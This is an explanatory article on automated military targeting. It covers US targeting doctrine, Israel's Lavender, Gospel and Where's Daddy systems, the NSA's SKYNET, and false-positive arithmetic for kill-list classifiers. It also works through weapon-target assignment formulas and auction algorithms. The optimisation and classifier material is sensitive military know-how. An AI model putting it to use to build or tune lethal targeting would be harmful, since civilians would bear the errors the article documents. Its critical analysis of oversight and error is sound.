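# Can algorithms and incentives take over decisions about whom to kill in war? Automated targeting, human oversight and proposed safeguards

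## Who decides, step by step, that a person or place will be attacked?

Targeting is how an armed force chooses what to attack, when and with which weapon. In the process, the force draws up a target list, or kill list, of people, places and objects it has selected for possible attack. For most of the last century, analysts compiled these lists by hand from photographs, intercepted messages and informants' reports, and commanders approved them. Armed forces now use software for parts of this work. Some programs pick out possible targets in drone video or phone records. Others rank the targets or propose a weapon for each, and some weapons find and strike a target on their own. The US military does much of its AI-assisted targeting on the Maven Smart System, which the company Palantir built. Ukraine rewards its units for kills with points they can exchange for more weapons.

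Defence ministries usually answer these public concerns by saying that a person, the approver, must consent before a strike. How much the approver really decides depends on what they know and on what other people or machines settled before the request arrived. A strike comes late in a long sequence called the targeting cycle. Soldiers call the combat version of this cycle the kill chain.

### From first sighting to strike

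The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a US doctrine manual on joint targeting, describes that sequence in detail. Doctrine sets out what ought to happen, but commanders may depart from it in exceptional circumstances, and other armed forces divide the work differently.

In a hypothetical case, an enemy force assembles attack drones in a workshop on the edge of a town, across the road from a clinic. A surveillance drone films trucks arriving every night, and an analyst has to work out what goes on inside. Under US doctrine, the analyst also asks what the workshop contributes to the enemy's whole drone force: whether other workshops could take over its output, how many finished drones the enemy has in store, and how long rebuilding would take. According to the US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, a target matters only to the extent that it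 enables something the commander needs to stop.

If the workshop looks important enough, the analyst nominates it and opens an electronic folder for intelligence, planning and legal information. Anyone who nominates a target must know what it is, what it does and for whom. Intelligence agencies may then vet the target by giving a second opinion on whether the analyst has understood it correctly, but their doubts do not bind the commander. The Joint Chiefs of Staff make vetting optional and reserve it for targets that the force could easily mistake for something else or that may also serve civilians, because vetting every target would overwhelm the agencies.

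Every candidate target goes through validation, in which a board or similar body confirms that the workshop fits the commander's objectives, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are a force's own orders on when it may use force. The workshop then goes on the joint target list or, if the commander attaches conditions such as a ban on cluster munitions, the restricted target list. The clinic belongs on a separate no-strike list, with schools, embassies, religious sites and other places protected by law or orders. Staff update the no-strike list continuously, but it covers only places that somebody has entered, so a clinic that opened last month may not be on any list.

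Air, land and naval commanders next nominate targets to attack in a given period. Staff merge the nominations into one ranked list and draw a cut line where they expect aircraft and munitions to run out. The joint force commander, who leads all the services in the operation, approves, rejects or changes the list. To do so, the commander must know how the workshop compares with the bridge ranked above it and the radar ranked below it, and that information is not in the workshop's own folder. The Joint Chiefs caution that removing one target can make a whole list ineffective, which gives a commander with doubts about the workshop a reason to leave it on the list.

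The choice of weapon begins before that approval, which depends partly on it. Specialists called weaponeers calculate which type of weapon, and how many, would do the desired damage, given the building's size and hardness and the weapon's angle of fall. Trained staff estimate the harm to bystanders for each option. One large bomb might flatten the workshop but bring down the front of the clinic, while two small ones might spare the clinic but leave half the machines working. A commander, such as the head of the air component, assigns the weapon and must know who will be nearby at the planned hour. The Joint Chiefs rule out deciding such cases "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process". When the expected civilian harm passes a set threshold, the decision goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

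On the day, headquarters orders the strike and a crew carries it out. The crew and its controllers must confirm that the building they are aiming at is the workshop in the target folder, and they keep checking until the weapon is released, in case ambulances have filled the road. Afterwards, analysts assess the damage to the workshop and the buildings around it and recommend whether to strike again.

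This process requires time that a force may not have. If a truck loaded with drones leaves the workshop an hour before the strike, it has no target folder or ranking, so the force uses dynamic targeting, a faster process with six steps: find, fix (establish exact position and identity), track, target, engage and assess. The Joint Chiefs require the same general standards but accept less detail. They also foresee that one aircraft with both cameras and weapons may perform every step after a much shorter approval.

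The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *What is the kill chain* follows the same six steps. The ministry reports that coordinating a fire mission by hand could take 15 to 20 minutes or longer from sighting to opening fire, a delay it regards as effectively unacceptable. It says AI mainly shortens each stage without replacing any. But shortening a stage can still change it, because people have less time to ask whether the truck carried drones or flour.

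### Three duties in the law of war

The people who plan and order an attack work under three legal duties, on which military lawyers advise them.

Distinction requires a force to direct its attacks only at military targets. If the enemy builds drones in a workshop near a clinic, the force may aim at the workshop but not the clinic. Proportionality forbids attacking even a lawful target when the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. If the workshop holds a dozen half-built drones and bombing it would probably kill forty patients, the commander must call off the strike. The duty of precautions requires the force to do what it feasibly can to verify the target and limit civilian harm. It might check again whether the enemy has moved out, and strike at night if the clinic is empty then.

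A casualty estimate covers only one side of the proportionality comparison. Harm to patients and the military advantage of destroying drones can't be measured in the same unit, so somebody has to judge what counts as excessive.

### Four decisions that a force can delegate separately

The many steps come down to four decisions, and a force can hand over any one of them while people keep the rest.

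| Decision | What it settles for the workshop | Who holds it in US doctrine | What software or a weapon could do instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a target | Whether the building counts as a target at all | Analysts, then a validation board | Flag the building because its truck traffic resembles that of known workshops |
| Ranking it | Whether the force attacks it today, later or never | The joint force commander | Sort the list by a score |
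| Assigning a weapon | How large the blast is and who else is within it | A component commander, on weaponeers' calculations | Pair the building with the nearest suitable aircraft or drone |
| Releasing force | Whether the strike goes ahead now | The commander who orders the strike and the crew that carries it out | Attack whatever matches a stored description |

Earlier decisions limit what later ones can correct, though public argument tends to focus on the release of force because that is when somebody dies. A pilot who sees an ambulance in the road can abort the attack, but can hardly re-examine an analyst's inference, drawn weeks before from truck movements, that the building is a drone factory.

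It also matters which of the four a critic means. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) distinguish software that processes intelligence, software that nominates targets, and weapons that act alone, and argue that an objection to one often does not hold for another. Faulty nominating software can put the wrong building on the list, but a faulty autonomous weapon can destroy the wrong building even when the list is right.

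### Software that advises and weapons that select

A decision-support system is software that proposes, ranks or describes targets or courses of action for a person to accept or reject. Armed forces have used such systems for decades. Early ones followed fixed rules, for example to calculate an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Newer ones learn patterns from large datasets. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, distinguish three functions of such software: describing (trucks visit this building every night), predicting (the next load leaves on Thursday) and recommending (strike at two in the morning with this bomb). Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, use the term "decision support" because it is common, but do not assume that the software strengthens human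 judgement, since in many cases it seems to weaken it.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs such weapons in the US military, contrasts it with a semi-autonomous weapon, which attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as such a group, but a model of tank does not. A missile that flies to the workshop's coordinates is therefore semi-autonomous, however sophisticated its guidance, while a drone that searches the district for anything resembling a drone truck is autonomous.

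Blanchard and Bruun point out that an autonomous weapon will attack a false positive, a person or object wrongly marked as a lawful target, unless something intervenes. A false positive from a decision-support system does harm only if a person believes it and acts on it. Autonomous weapons operate while a force is carrying out its attack, whereas decision-support systems can shape the whole targeting cycle, from the first list to the final damage report.

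In practice, the same weapon can move between these categories. The American Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage the target the system has detected and selected, and an auto-fire mode, in which the system engages by itself. An order or a switch changes the mode, and the hardware stays the same.

Events during an attack can also change which category a weapon falls into. In a 2026 memorandum, the White House told the Pentagon to review and update its directive within 90 days. Just Security's article on that review, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, describes a case that the directive's 2023 wording leaves open. A brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. If the drones then hunt for the tanks one by one,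 it is unclear whether a person or the machines selected those targets.

### In, on and out of the loop

A second set of terms describes the person's role instead of the weapon's. With a human "in the loop", the system waits for a person to approve each attack. With a human "on the loop", it attacks unless a supervising person stops it. With a human "out of the loop", nobody approves or supervises the attack once the weapon is active. Just Security roughly matches "in" to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous weapons and "on" to its operator-supervised autonomous weapons. The Israeli Harpy, a drone that has been able to find and destroy enemy radars by itself since the early 1990s, is close to "out of the loop".

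Whether an operator is in or on the loop also depends on orders. The US company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone with an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must still make the final decision on each target, which puts the operator in the loop. The US Department of Defense requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not specify what is appropriate or insist on either position.

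The larger weakness of terms like "human in the loop" is that they usually describe only one of the four decisions. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine states that its forces keep a human in the loop because a person makes the final decision to engage. In the same account, software detects enemy equipment in video and algorithms help choose the means of attack. So a person can decide whether to release force while software has a large part in identifying the target and assigning the weapon.

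### Three ways to lose the decision

People could lose control over these decisions in three ways, and only one of them removes the approver.

The plainest case is open delegation, in which a commander switches a Patriot battery to auto-fire, or sends a drone to hunt through a district, and nobody judges the individual target. People have still decided, earlier and in general terms, which shapes or signals count as a target, in what area and for how long.

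Nominal approval is approval given without the time, information or freedom to refuse that a real decision needs. An officer who has twenty seconds to judge a marked rooftop with a high score, and forty more rooftops to review, cannot know about the clinic unless the software shows it. Blanchard and Bruun warn that a person who relies too heavily on such software may become a "passive approver" of its recommendations. They link this to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong.

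Rewards can influence who is attacked even without an algorithm. Suppose that a unit earns more points for killing a drone crew than for cutting a supply road, and exchanges those points for the drones it needs next month. It will look for drone crews. The points then partly determine which targets take priority, a decision that doctrine assigns to the joint force commander, even though no officer ordered the change. The approver may examine each proposed strike carefully and still never consider the supply road, because nobody looked for it.

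## How does software put a name or a building on a kill list?

Armed forces kept target lists in databases long before software could learn from examples. In the Phoenix programme in South Vietnam, from 1967 to 1972, the CIA, the US military and the South Vietnamese government tried to dismantle the Viet Cong's underground organisation of party officials, tax collectors, recruiters and couriers. District offices built files on suspects from informants' reports and interrogations, and staff in Saigon kept the records on a computer. Headquarters set quotas for "neutralisations", which could mean killing, capturing or winning over a suspect. Officials short of their quota had a reason to record people killed in ordinary firefights as members of the organisation, and villagers could denounce people they owed money to. The US counted more than 80,000 people neutralised, including more than 26,000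 killed, but nobody knows how many of them had worked for the Viet Cong.

In its drone campaigns after 2001, the United States kept databases of named suspects. From 2008 the CIA also carried out signature strikes in Pakistan, attacks on people whose names it did not know but whose behaviour fitted a pattern, or signature, such as armed men driving from a suspected training camp towards the Afghan border. Phone records could help find targets. Michael Hayden, a former head of both the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), said in 2014, "We kill people based on metadata." Metadata are records of who called whom, when and from where, without the words spoken. The New York Times reported in 2012 that US officials counted every man of fighting age in a strike zone as a militant unless intelligence cleared him after his death. Such a rule would make a pattern that picked out farmers look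 about as accurate as one that picked out fighters.

### From known fighters to a score for everyone

In a signature strike, people decide which behaviour counts as suspicious. A classifier is software that learns this from examples and then sorts people or objects into categories, in this case probable targets and the rest.

The most fully described case is Lavender, a system the Israeli military used to assess people in Gaza. Much of what is publicly known about it comes from *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine. The investigation is based on interviews with six anonymous intelligence officers who had first-hand experience of AI-generated targets in the war that began in October 2023. The army disputes much of their account, but two senior officers of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence division, had already described the same method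 publicly, one in a book and one in a lecture.

The developers of such a classifier start with labelled records of people whom analysts already believe to be fighters. They don't need a list of confirmed civilians. Everyone else is unlabelled, and that group includes both civilians and unidentified fighters. Human Rights Watch (2024) studied a February 2023 presentation by Unit 8200's head of AI and identified this technique as "positive unlabeled learning". The organisation believes the tool in the presentation was either Lavender or another program built on the same technology.

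Each person is then represented by a row of measurements, called features. Yossi Sariel, who took command of Unit 8200 in 2021, gives examples in the book he published under a pen name that year, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. The Washington Post, which interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the Israeli systems, reported that appearing in Hamas's own files could also raise a person's score. People choose the features at first, but Sariel expected the software to find more by itself.

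The software gives weight to features that are common among the labelled people and rare among the rest, and combines them into a score. Officers who spoke to +972 said Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. Finally, somebody chooses the score above which a person becomes a possible target. The head of AI said in his lecture that his unit ranked the results and set this threshold itself.

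Positive unlabelled learning can't give the probability that someone is a fighter without a guess at the total number of fighters, even though a score from 1 to 100 looks like a probability. The software can estimate the chance that a person with a given record is already among the army's known fighters. Charles Elkan and Keith Noto showed in 2008 that dividing this figure by the share of all fighters whom the army already knows gives the probability that the person is a fighter. If the software's estimate for a man is 4% and the army knows a tenth of all fighters, the chance that he is one is 40%. If there are half as many fighters as the army thought, it knows a fifth of them, and the chance is only 20%.

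The calculation also assumes that the known fighters are a random sample of all fighters, which is unlikely because intelligence services know more about commanders than about foot soldiers. A senior officer whom +972 calls B. said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war, yet most of the people Lavender marked were junior. If the training examples were mainly senior men, the software learned how commanders live and communicate, and was then used to identify foot soldiers.

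A more basic problem is that the labels can count non-fighters as fighters. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told +972 Magazine that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included employees of the Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers. Hamas governed Gaza, so people who worked for its ministries were not necessarily fighters. If rescue workers are labelled as fighters, the software will also give higher scores to other people whose calls resemble theirs.

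Features can also lose their meaning in war. In peacetime, a man who changes his phone and address every few months may be hiding. But by late November 2023 the war had displaced some 1.7 million people in Gaza, by the UN's figures, and residents were losing, lending and passing on their phones. Some features also depend on other software that makes mistakes. The Washington Post reports that an internal audit found Israeli programs for processing Arabic had failed to interpret key slang. Hamas members often said "watermelon" when they meant a bomb, and the software could not tell them from people talking about fruit.

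### What happens when the cut-off moves

Even a classifier with good labels and features will produce many false positives when it searches a large population for a small group. Consider a hypothetical territory with 1,000,000 adults, of whom 30,000 are fighters. With a strict cut-off, the classifier flags 80% of the fighters and 1% of everyone else, while with a loose one it flags 95% of the fighters and 5% of everyone else.

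| | Strict cut-off | Loose cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters flagged | 24,000 | 28,500 |
| Civilians flagged | 9,700 | 48,500 |
| Length of the list | 33,700 | 77,000 |
| Precision | 71% | 37% |

Precision is the share of flagged people who are fighters. Even a 1% error rate puts many civilians on the list because it applies to 970,000 people, while the 80% catch rate applies to only 30,000 fighters.

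A commander who loosens the cut-off adds 4,500 fighters and 38,800 civilians to the list. Only about one in ten of these new names is correct, a smaller share than on the whole list. A force that has already attacked everyone on the strict list and wants more targets will be working from the new names.

Overall accuracy is a misleading measure here. The strict classifier sorts 98.4% of the population correctly, but a program that flagged nobody would sort 97% correctly.

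An officer can change the threshold in an afternoon. B. told +972 that the army lowered it on days without enough targets, under constant pressure from above to supply more. When the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, Lavender flagged police officers and civil defence personnel. Sylvia (2025) argues that, if the system is reliable, a high threshold would reduce deaths from mistaken identity, while a low one could make a campaign effectively indiscriminate.

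### SKYNET and the search for couriers

The rarer the people an agency is looking for, the larger the share of its software's matches that are false. The NSA's SKYNET programme searched phone records in Pakistan for al-Qaeda couriers. Slides from 2012, which Edward Snowden leaked and The Intercept published in 2015, describe an analysis of 55 million phone users. The software used data on where they travelled, whom they called and how often they switched off their phones or swapped SIM cards.

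According to the slides, the best version missed half of the known couriers and wrongly flagged 0.008% of other people. An earlier version had wrongly flagged 0.18%. In a population of 55 million, the best version would wrongly flag about 4,400 people and the earlier one about 99,000.

The share of flagged people who would be couriers depends on the total number of couriers, which nobody outside al-Qaeda knew. If there were 1,000, the best version would flag 4,900 people, of whom 500 would be couriers, a precision of about 10%. The earlier version's precision would be half of one percent. Half of the people flagged by the best version would be couriers only if Pakistan had 8,800 al-Qaeda couriers.

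The tests were also weak. The NSA had only seven known couriers, so catching or missing one changed the measured catch rate by 14 percentage points. The statistician Patrick Ball told Ars Technica in 2016 that testing on the same small group used for training made the results look far better than they were. Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, was one of the people who scored highest. His work took him to meetings with militants, so his travel and calls may well have resembled a courier's.

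There is no public evidence that the United States attacked anyone based on a SKYNET score alone. Nadibaidze and colleagues class the programme as software for describing data and predicting people's roles and networks. A precision of 10% may be useful for choosing 4,900 phones to watch more closely, but it would be catastrophic for choosing missile targets.

### Why the true error rate is so hard to find

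Measuring precision requires independent evidence of which flagged people are fighters. A hospital testing a new cancer scan can compare the results with biopsies. Intelligence analysts usually can't question the people on a target list, so they check the names against intercepts and files, often the same material that produced the score. If a plumber regularly phones a Hamas commander, the software and the analyst may both mistake him for a fighter.

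Fighters the software missed are even harder to count, because they aren't on the list being checked. A strike can also destroy evidence of whether the target was a fighter. If a house collapses on everyone inside, investigators may find no weapon, but that proves little about a man who was asleep at home.

Software predictions can also look like independent evidence. Former officials told the Washington Post that senior commanders received daily intelligence reports that did not distinguish between software predictions and information from human sources. One doubted that even the people who prepared the reports knew the difference. The British defence institute RUSI, in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, found no sign that the army had a process for correcting Lavender's model while it was in use.

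### Lavender's 37,000 names

The only published error rate for Lavender comes from early in the war, when intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people the software had marked and judged 90% of them to be affiliated with Hamas. Officers told +972 that the army then gave sweeping approval, about two weeks into the war, to adopt the lists without examining why the software had chosen each name. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each name.

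The sample of 300 names was large enough that chance would move the result by only three or four percentage points. The 90% figure also measures precision, so it already accounts for the rarity of fighters, which makes many other accuracy claims misleading. In a population like the invented one, the software would have to wrongly flag fewer than four in every thousand civilians to produce a list of 37,000 names with 90% precision.

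The 90% figure measured affiliation with Hamas, which is a looser test than membership of its armed wing. One of +972's sources said he did not know whether to count someone who helps Hamas without a salary, or someone who left years ago. The figure also applied only to the cut-off in force when the staff drew their sample. After an officer lowered the cut-off, nobody could assume that the figure still held.

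Four of the officers said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people. At 90% precision, 3,700 of them would have been marked by mistake. *‘A mass assassination factory’*, an earlier +972 Magazine investigation, reported an Israeli estimate of about 30,000 Hamas members in Gaza. By that estimate, a list of 37,000 could have been at most about 81% correct, even if it included every Hamas member. Part of the gap may be members of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group that Lavender also covered, or the estimate may have been too low. Precision may also have fallen well below 90% by the time the list was longest. B.'s remarks about police officers and civil defence workers fit that explanation, though they don't prove it.

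The army did not attack all 37,000 people on the list of potential targets. B. spoke of "thousands" killed. The officers disagree about timing. One said that the mass bombing of junior operatives lasted only a week or two and then stopped, mainly to save bombs. Others said that approval to use Lavender's lists so freely came at about the end of that period. The officers may remember a confused few weeks differently, but their disagreement makes it hard to say how many strikes Lavender's names led to.

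The Washington Post's reporting broadly supports this picture. Before the war, two pieces of human-derived intelligence had to confirm a prediction from Lavender. Two people told the newspaper that the army reduced this to one at the outset of the war, and a soldier said that poorly trained troops sometimes attacked without any corroboration. So the army still required some human intelligence, but some units appear to have ignored that rule. +972 instead reported that officers had general permission to treat the list almost as an order.

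Some of the officers defended the method. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism much more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another argued that an army at war has no time to investigate every junior militant and must accept a margin of error. These are serious arguments, because angry and exhausted people also choose the wrong targets, and nobody has published the precision of the lists that Israeli analysts made by hand. But by this reasoning a list is acceptable if enough of the names are right, whereas the law of war requires an attacker to verify each target. Human Rights Watch points out that this law presumes a person to be a civilian. A score based on a person's associates can reverse that presumption without anyone examining his case.

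### Gospel's list of buildings

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, recommends places to attack. It combines satellite images, intercepted messages and other data to point analysts to buildings and sites that may have a military use. The Washington Post describes it as an umbrella system that also receives estimates from other programs, including Lavender.

The reliability of such a recommendation depends on the kind of place it concerns. One image-recognition program searched thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide its digging when it buried rockets. A former officer said the tools cut a week of work to 30 minutes. An analyst who receives such a tip can check the photograph for the fabric.

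A family home, by contrast, usually looks like any other home and gets onto the list because of who lives there. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) compares Gospel to a recommendation engine that might suggest a place to an analyst interested in a particular man. In Gaza, that place would probably be the family home. Any mistake about the man then becomes a mistake about the building, and examining the building more closely won't reveal it.

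Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military, said that analysts had at times produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the AI system produced 100 a day once the army activated it in the 2021 war. The number of targets Israel attacked also rose steeply, but not until 2023. The totals below come from +972 Magazine.

| Israeli operation in Gaza | Length in days | Targets attacked | Average per day |
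|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 22 | 3,400 | 155 |
| 2012 | 8 | about 1,500 | 188 |
| 2014 | 51 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 11 | 1,500 | 136 |
| 2023, opening phase | 35 | 15,000 | 429 |

Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that the air force ran out of targets of military value after three weeks in 2014 and after ten days in 2021. These shortages had unintentionally limited the bombing. With software that could add targets faster than aircraft could strike them, the army could keep bombing.

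Gospel does not account for the whole increase. The army began the war with a stock of targets that analysts had compiled over years and, according to the Washington Post, turned to Gospel when that stock ran low. At the rate Kochavi gave for 2021, the system would have supplied 3,500 targets in 35 days, less than a quarter of the total. The increase also reflects a human decision to broaden what counted as a target. By the army's own figures, 1,329 of the 2,687 targets it bombed in the first five days were "power targets", a category that includes residential towers and public buildings. One source who had taken part in earlier offensives said that he and his colleagues were told to look for high-rises in which they could attribute half a floor to Hamas.

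David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, made a similar point to The National (2024). He warned against attributing "almost supernatural powers" to large datasets and said that if things were going wrong, the cause was bad human rules, not malfunctioning machines. In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) gives the software a larger role, arguing that it generated targets at unprecedented speed and made mass bombardment look like thousands of separate, legally defensible decisions. The two positions are largely compatible, because Israel combined a permissive rule with fast software. A permissive rule does limited damage if analysts need a week to find each building that satisfies it, as does fast software under a strict rule.

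### Where's Daddy and the moment of attack

An air force needs to know when to strike, as well as whom and where. Where's Daddy, a program that +972 Magazine revealed in its Lavender investigation, tracked people on the list and alerted a targeting officer when they entered their homes. The officers said that the army preferred to attack people there, usually at night, because they were easier to find at home than during military activity. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Israeli military uses a tool with this function, but could not confirm further technical details.

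The program tracks a phone and treats its location as the person's. Human Rights Watch considers phone location too inaccurate to show that a particular person is in a particular place. Nearby cell towers give only a phone's approximate location, and the war in Gaza had damaged the network and cut the electricity people needed to charge their phones. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes happened because a target had given his phone to a son, an older brother or a stranger, whom the army then bombed at home.

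Errors compound across the stages. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the list correctly identifies a man as a fighter nine times in ten, that the phone is his nine times in ten, and that he is at home with it nine times in ten when the alert arrives. If these errors are independent, a strike will find the intended fighter about 73% of the time. An error rate for Lavender alone would leave out more than half of the failures.

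Amnesty International investigated an October 10, 2023 attack on an apartment building in Gaza City's Sheikh Radwan neighbourhood, which killed 40 people. It found that a Hamas member had lived on an upper floor but was out at the time. Nobody has publicly connected the strike with a particular program, but it shows how an attack can fail even when the information about who lives in a building is correct.

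Relatively junior people could decide whom the software tracked. One source told +972 that he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system in one day, on his own initiative, because the number of attacks had fallen. He later thought that someone more senior should have made such a serious decision. Under the US doctrine that the Joint Chiefs describe, a validation board and then the joint force commander would have considered those names, but here one officer could change the list by copying entries from one program into another.

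### What the Israeli army denies

The army rejects this account. In The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it said it uses no AI system to identify terrorists or try to predict whether a person is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It also said analysts must examine every target independently.

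The Israeli military (IDF, 2024) keeps to this position in a longer official explanation, last updated in October 2026. It acknowledges that Habsora suggests physical objects for an analyst to research. It says an analyst must then check the basis of the suggestion, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. It also says that neither Habsora nor Lavender may be the sole basis for identifying a target.

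The army's denial that it tries to predict who is a terrorist is hard to reconcile with what its own officers have said. In his lecture, the head of AI at Unit 8200 described a tool for "finding new terrorists" and said the unit had used it in the 2021 war to identify commanders of Hamas missile squads. The army's statement about Lavender might still be literally true if Lavender is a database and a separate program calculates the scores. Outsiders can't check this because the army hasn't given anyone independent access to its systems.

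The army and the officers disagree about human review partly because the army is describing its regulations and the officers are describing what people did in the first weeks of a war. Both accounts could be accurate, as the Washington Post's sources suggest when they recall a rule that was then neglected. The phrase "sole basis" also leaves room for heavy reliance on Lavender. If Lavender supplies a name and an analyst only confirms that the voice on the phone is male, Lavender is no longer the sole basis for the decision, even though the decision rests almost entirely on its output. Opinio Juris concedes that the tools could have been a useful start if the army had employed enough analysts to investigate each of the 37,000 people and each recommended location.

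More recent criticism concerns the system's design as well as its use. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), the German news site Netzpolitik interviewed Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak about an analysis concluding that Lavender violates the law of war. If that conclusion is right, more careful officers alone would not make the system lawful.

### From Gaza to Iran

Sources told +972 that by April 2024 the Israeli army had stopped generating large numbers of junior targets to attack in their homes. They gave American pressure as one reason. Another was that most homes in Gaza were damaged or destroyed and almost everyone had moved, so software that linked people to addresses had little accurate data to use.

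Israel seems to have used Habsora and Lavender again in the 2026 war with Iran. Ynet's *The first AI war?* cites foreign reports that it did, but this evidence is second-hand and leaves unclear what the programs did in a country where Israel had far less surveillance than in Gaza.

Israeli officials have been more open about another system. They told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that a new, classified AI platform searches several streams of data for clues to the lives and movements of Iran's leaders. Unlike Lavender, this platform does not have to infer from someone's phone contacts that he belongs on the list, because the names of a country's leaders are public. The false-positive calculation for a population of millions therefore does not apply. The platform can still be wrong about where a leader is and who is with him.

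## How does software rank targets and match weapons to them?

A force with 300 targets and 200 missiles must decide which targets get one missile, which get two and which get none. Operations researchers call this the weapon-target assignment problem, and the economist Alan Manne set it out mathematically in 1958. Much of the later research concerns air defence, where a battery may have only minutes to share out its interceptors among incoming missiles, but the same mathematics applies to assigning bombs to buildings.

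### The formula

In the standard version, as set out by Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues (2026), in *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems*, the software looks for the plan that minimises

Σⱼ Vⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

Here j stands for a target and i for a weapon. Vⱼ is the target's value, a number representing how much the force wants to destroy it, and pᵢⱼ is the probability that weapon i destroys target j. The decision is xᵢⱼ, which is 1 if the plan assigns weapon i to target j and 0 if it doesn't. Each weapon can go to only one target.

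The symbol Π means "multiply over all the weapons". The product is the chance that the target survives everything sent at it, assuming that one weapon's success or failure doesn't affect another's. A weapon that goes elsewhere has an exponent of 0, so its factor is 1 and doesn't change the product. The software multiplies each target's value by its chance of survival and adds up the results (Σ). The total is the value the enemy can expect to have left.

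Suppose target 1 is worth 10 and target 2 is worth 6. Weapon A destroys target 1 with probability 0.8 and target 2 with probability 0.7. Weapon B destroys target 1 with probability 0.7 and target 2 with probability 0.2.

An obvious method, taking the best single match first, can miss the best plan. Sending A at target 1 destroys an expected value of 8. B can then add 1.4 by also attacking target 1, in case A fails, or 1.2 by attacking target 2. The method therefore sends both at target 1, for a total of 9.4. The best plan sends A at target 2, for 4.2, and B at target 1, for 7, a total of 11.2. This plan is better because B is nearly as good as A against target 1 but far worse against target 2.

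If every weapon fires, two weapons and two targets allow four plans, but twenty of each allow about 10²⁶, too many for any computer to check one by one. The software also can't judge each match separately, because the benefit of sending one weapon at a target depends on whether another is going there too. Stuart Lloyd and Hans Witsenhausen proved in 1986 that this matching problem is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method guaranteed to solve every large case quickly.

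Pytlak and colleagues write that solving the original formula takes at least several tens of minutes for 200 weapons and 200 targets, but that newer methods can handle more than 10,000 of each. These methods treat every group of weapons that could attack a target as a ready-made package. They start with a few packages and add another only if it would improve the plan.

The calculation gets harder when a force can shoot, check the damage and shoot again. An exact plan must allow for every combination of targets that might survive the first round, and 100 targets have about 10³⁰ combinations. Pytlak and colleagues avoid this by planning only a limited way ahead and replanning as new targets appear. Their software may therefore change the plan many times after a person last looked at the values it is based on.

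### Weapons that "bid" for targets

Auction algorithms are another way to find a good plan. *Auction Algorithms*, by Bertsekas, explains the method, which he first proposed in 1979 for matching people with objects one to one. The program uses prices to settle competing claims, but these are only numbers in the calculation, and nobody pays them.

The program starts by setting the price of both targets to zero. It then takes the two weapons in turn and, for each, bids on the target with the highest expected value after subtracting the price. Each bid raises that target's price by the gap between the weapon's best and second-best options, plus a small fixed amount, here 0.1.

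Weapon A would gain 8 from target 1 and 4.2 from target 2, so it bids for target 1 and raises the price to 3.9. After subtracting that price, B would still gain 3.1 from target 1, against 1.2 from target 2, so it outbids A and raises the price to 5.9. A would now gain only 2.1 from target 1, so it takes target 2 instead. The auction produces the plan worth 11.2, which the best-match-first method missed.

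Without the fixed amount, weapons could compete forever for equally attractive targets without raising a price. The fixed amount can make the final plan slightly worse than the best one, but Bertsekas shows that the loss is never more than the fixed amount times the number of bidders, or 0.2 in this case.

His basic version can't send two weapons at one target. *Distributed Marginal Return* (Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction by having each weapon bid the improvement it would make to the current plan. Each drone or battery has only the details of its own weapons and a shared list of target numbers and values. They exchange bids directly and arrive at a plan without a central command node. They transmit as rarely as possible because radio signals can give away their positions. In simulations, this method produced better plans than two earlier methods and needed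 less communication. But without a central node, commanders lose the obvious place to review the plan as it forms, so human control depends more on the values and limits people enter beforehand.

### Who sets the values

Suppose an officer rates target 2 at 3 instead of 6. The best plan now sends both weapons at target 1, because that is worth 9.4 and splitting them is worth 9.1. The plan switches when target 2's value, V, falls below about 3.4, where 7 + 0.7V equals 9.4. An officer who types 3 instead of 4 has decided that nobody will attack target 2, perhaps without realising it. If the officer rates a target high enough, the plan will include an attack on it regardless of who is inside.

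Targeting staff scored targets long before they had this kind of software. In the American CARVER method, they rate each target on criticality, accessibility, recuperability (how quickly the enemy could repair it), vulnerability, effect and recognisability, and add up the ratings. Even this simple sum involves a judgement about how much each factor should count, since a target that is easy to reach can outrank one that matters more.

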